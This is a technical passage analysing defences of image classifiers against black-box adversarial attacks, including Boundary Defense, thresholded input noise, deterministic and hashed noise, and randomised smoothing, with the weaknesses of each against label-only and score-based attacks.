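Ordinary images mostly get confident predictions, whereas a decision-boundary attack has to query points where two classes are nearly tied. A defender can therefore add noise only to uncertain predictions without affecting most users. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every class probability whenever the highest probability is below a threshold θ.

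With θ = 0.3, the defence cost ImageNet networks between 0.5 and 1.5 points of clean accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, even higher thresholds cost almost nothing, except for 1.5 points on a weaker CIFAR-10 network. In targeted attacks that use only labels, the success rates fell from 100% to:

| Dataset and threshold | Sign-OPT | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, θ = 0.5 | 4% | 17% | 38% |
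| MNIST, θ = 0.7 | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, θ = 0.5 | 4% | not reported | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, θ = 0.7 | 0% | not reported | 7% |
| ImageNet, θ = 0.1 | 14% | 0% | 34% |
| ImageNet, θ = 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These success rates include every attack whose final image gets the target label, however far that image is from the original. A targeted attack starts from an image of the target class, so an attacker who returned that image unchanged would score close to 100%. For the same reason, six CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness all had a 100% attack success rate in the paper's comparison, even though such training typically moves the boundary farther away. A rate of 0% under Boundary Defense means that the attacks ended on images with unreliable labels. Moving such an image further into the target region, until the target's probability exceeded θ, would switch the noise off but leave the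 image farther from the original. Aithal and Li also plot Sign-OPT's success rate within various distance limits, and the defence reduces that too.

With 1,000 classes, this noise is very strong. The largest of 1,000 independent draws is typically about 0.32, above the threshold of 0.3. If the leading class has a probability of 0.25, an unrelated class outscores it about three-quarters of the time. A targeted attack then rarely gets its target label, and an untargeted attack gets wrong labels throughout the uncertain region.

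However, the noise has the same distribution for every class, so the class with the highest probability before the noise remains the most likely label after it. The majority-vote boundary is therefore exactly the boundary of the undefended network. In the example, if the runner-up has a probability of 0.15, the leader wins about 24% of queries and the runner-up about 4%, so a few dozen repeats usually identify the leader. Aithal and Li tested attacks with budgets of up to 10¹⁰ queries and various step sizes, but not attacks that vote over repeated queries.

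A threshold of 0.3 also leaves part of the boundary unprotected. Where two classes tie at a probability of 0.45 each, the defence adds no noise and the labels stay deterministic. The ImageNet attacks may have failed before they reached such points, because a blend of two images can spread the probability over many classes.

Zimmer and colleagues apply the same idea to existing defences. They add noise to the input, crop and resize it at random, or compress it with JPEG, but only when the highest class probability is below a threshold τ. Where two classes tie for the lead, neither probability can exceed one half, so any threshold above 0.5 covers the whole boundary. For input noise with σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, Zimmer and colleagues report these results against PopSkipJump:

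| Threshold τ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 1 (noise on every image) | 82% | 71% |

At τ = 0.8, the defence keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and about half of the robustness gain. The gain over the undefended network is about 12 points, not much larger than the sampling error of a comparison between two groups of 100 images. Under the same attack, PopSkipJump, an adversarially trained network with 91% clean accuracy kept 83% accuracy, compared with 43% for thresholded random cropping.

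The JPEG results are even less certain. Zimmer and colleagues tested JPEG against SurFree, which needs deterministic answers. On CIFAR-100, at one quality setting, accuracy under attack was 79%, 47%, 90%, 51%, 94%, 85%, 49% and 85% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1. Neither sampling error nor a gradual effect of the threshold can explain swings of 40 points. SurFree probably succeeded in some runs and got stuck in others.

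The ImageNet results show that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. With 40,000 queries and a distance limit of 21, the undefended network kept 97% accuracy against PopSkipJump but only 61% against SurFree, so adversarial examples existed within the limit for at least 39% of the images in the SurFree test. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on another ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.84 with half as many queries. PopSkipJump's high failure rate therefore seems to come from the way it used its queries, and a defence tested only against it would have looked highly effective even if it gave no protection.

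### Deterministic rules and hashed noise

*Dashed Line Defense*, a paper from February 2026, gives a reason to prefer a deterministic rule to a random one against attacks that use scores. The defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals, and each interval into narrow strips. In half of the strips, the reported margin rises with the true one, and in the others it falls as the true one rises. An attacker who sees the reported margin improve therefore can't tell whether the true margin improved. The defence never changes the label, so the paper concludes that it has no effect on label-only attacks.

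In a random version, a coin toss decides whether the reported margin follows the rising or the falling rule. The attacker can repeat a query until two different values appear. The larger one must come from the rising rule, so it reliably indicates the true margin.

The experiments don't test this weakness, because none of the four attack tactics repeated a query. Under the standard Square attack, a WideResNet kept 72.3% accuracy with the deterministic rule and 70.2% with the random one. Deterministic rules are also vulnerable, because an attacker can learn them. AAA, which is also deterministic, kept 61.7% accuracy on one network under the standard attack, but only 41.5% once the attacker alternated between lowering and raising the reported margin.

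A defender can apply the same reasoning to labels by deriving the noise from the image. The classifier computes a hash of the image, a number that changes unpredictably if even one pixel value changes, and uses it as the starting value for a random number generator. The same image then always gets the same noise, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The hash must depend on a secret key, because otherwise an attacker who knows the method could calculate the noise and work out exactly which point the network classified.

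Hashed noise makes labels repeatable but destroys continuity. Two images that differ by one level in one pixel value are 0.004 apart but get unrelated noise. With σ = 0.01 and a slope of 146 per unit, the noise alone makes their margins differ by about 2. Without it, the difference would be at most about 0.6. Close to the boundary, right and wrong labels form a fixed speckled pattern, so there is no normal vector to estimate at that scale.

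The attacker can get round this by averaging over neighbouring images. Changing one pixel value by one level typically changes the distance to the boundary by about 0.00001 but produces a new draw of noise. A vote over 100 such neighbours therefore works almost as well as querying the same image 100 times would against ordinary input noise.

Hashing also makes chance errors permanent. With σ = 0.01, an image 0.02 units on the correct side of a flat boundary has a 2.3% chance of getting a wrong label. If the noise is fresh for each query, the next query usually returns the correct label, but noise that depends on the hash gives the same wrong label every time. An attacker who tries neighbouring images then needs about 44 on average to find one that the classifier always gets wrong.

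Replies that depend on earlier queries break determinism too.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing returns the majority label over noisy copies of an image. Let η be normal noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and let

$$p_c(x)=P\big(C(x+\eta)=c\big)$$

be the share of votes for class c in an unlimited vote. By the bound of Pinot and colleagues, each share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ.

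The noise limits the second derivatives as well. Move the image in a direction v of length one, and let z be the component of the noise along v, measured in units of σ. The second derivative of p_c in that direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[\mathbf 1_c\,(z^2-1)\big],$$

where E is the average over the noise and 1_c equals 1 when the noisy copy gets label c and 0 otherwise. It is largest if the label is c exactly when z² exceeds 1, which gives a limit that holds for any classifier:

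$$|p_c''|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\approx\frac{0.48}{\sigma^2}.$$

The gradient of each share therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.48/σ². For the difference between two classes' shares, both limits double.

This smoothness gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the original class has 90% of the votes. Its share can fall by at most 1.6 per unit of distance, so it stays above one half within a radius of 0.25. No other class can win the vote in that region, however many queries an attacker makes.

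The limit on second derivatives restricts the curvature of the majority-vote boundary only where the difference between the vote shares has a nonzero slope, and it allows far sharper bends where that slope is small. Even at the steepest possible slope, 0.80/σ, it allows a curvature of 1.2/σ, or about 5 for σ = 0.25. Sun's estimate for a network smoothed with that noise corresponds to a curvature of only about 0.07 at distances of 30 to 40.

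Smoothing doesn't even guarantee a normal vector everywhere. For the earlier margin S = xy, whose boundary consists of two crossing lines, the difference between the wrong and right shares after smoothing is

$$\big(2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1\big)\big(2\Phi(y/\sigma)-1\big),$$

which is still zero along both lines and still has a zero gradient at the crossing.

A real system takes a finite number of votes, so its labels still vary. With n votes between two classes and a flat underlying boundary, the random error in the vote share is equivalent to moving the image by about 1.25σ/√n. For σ = 0.25 and 1,000 votes, that is about 0.01, the same effect as input noise with σ = 0.01 on a single query. Reducing the error to the height of HopSkipJump's probes when the original image is 5 units away would take about 10¹³ votes per query.

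Using the same 1,000 noise patterns for every image would make the labels repeatable. But each class's share of the votes would then jump by at least 0.001 whenever it changed, so it would no longer be a Lipschitz function of the image.
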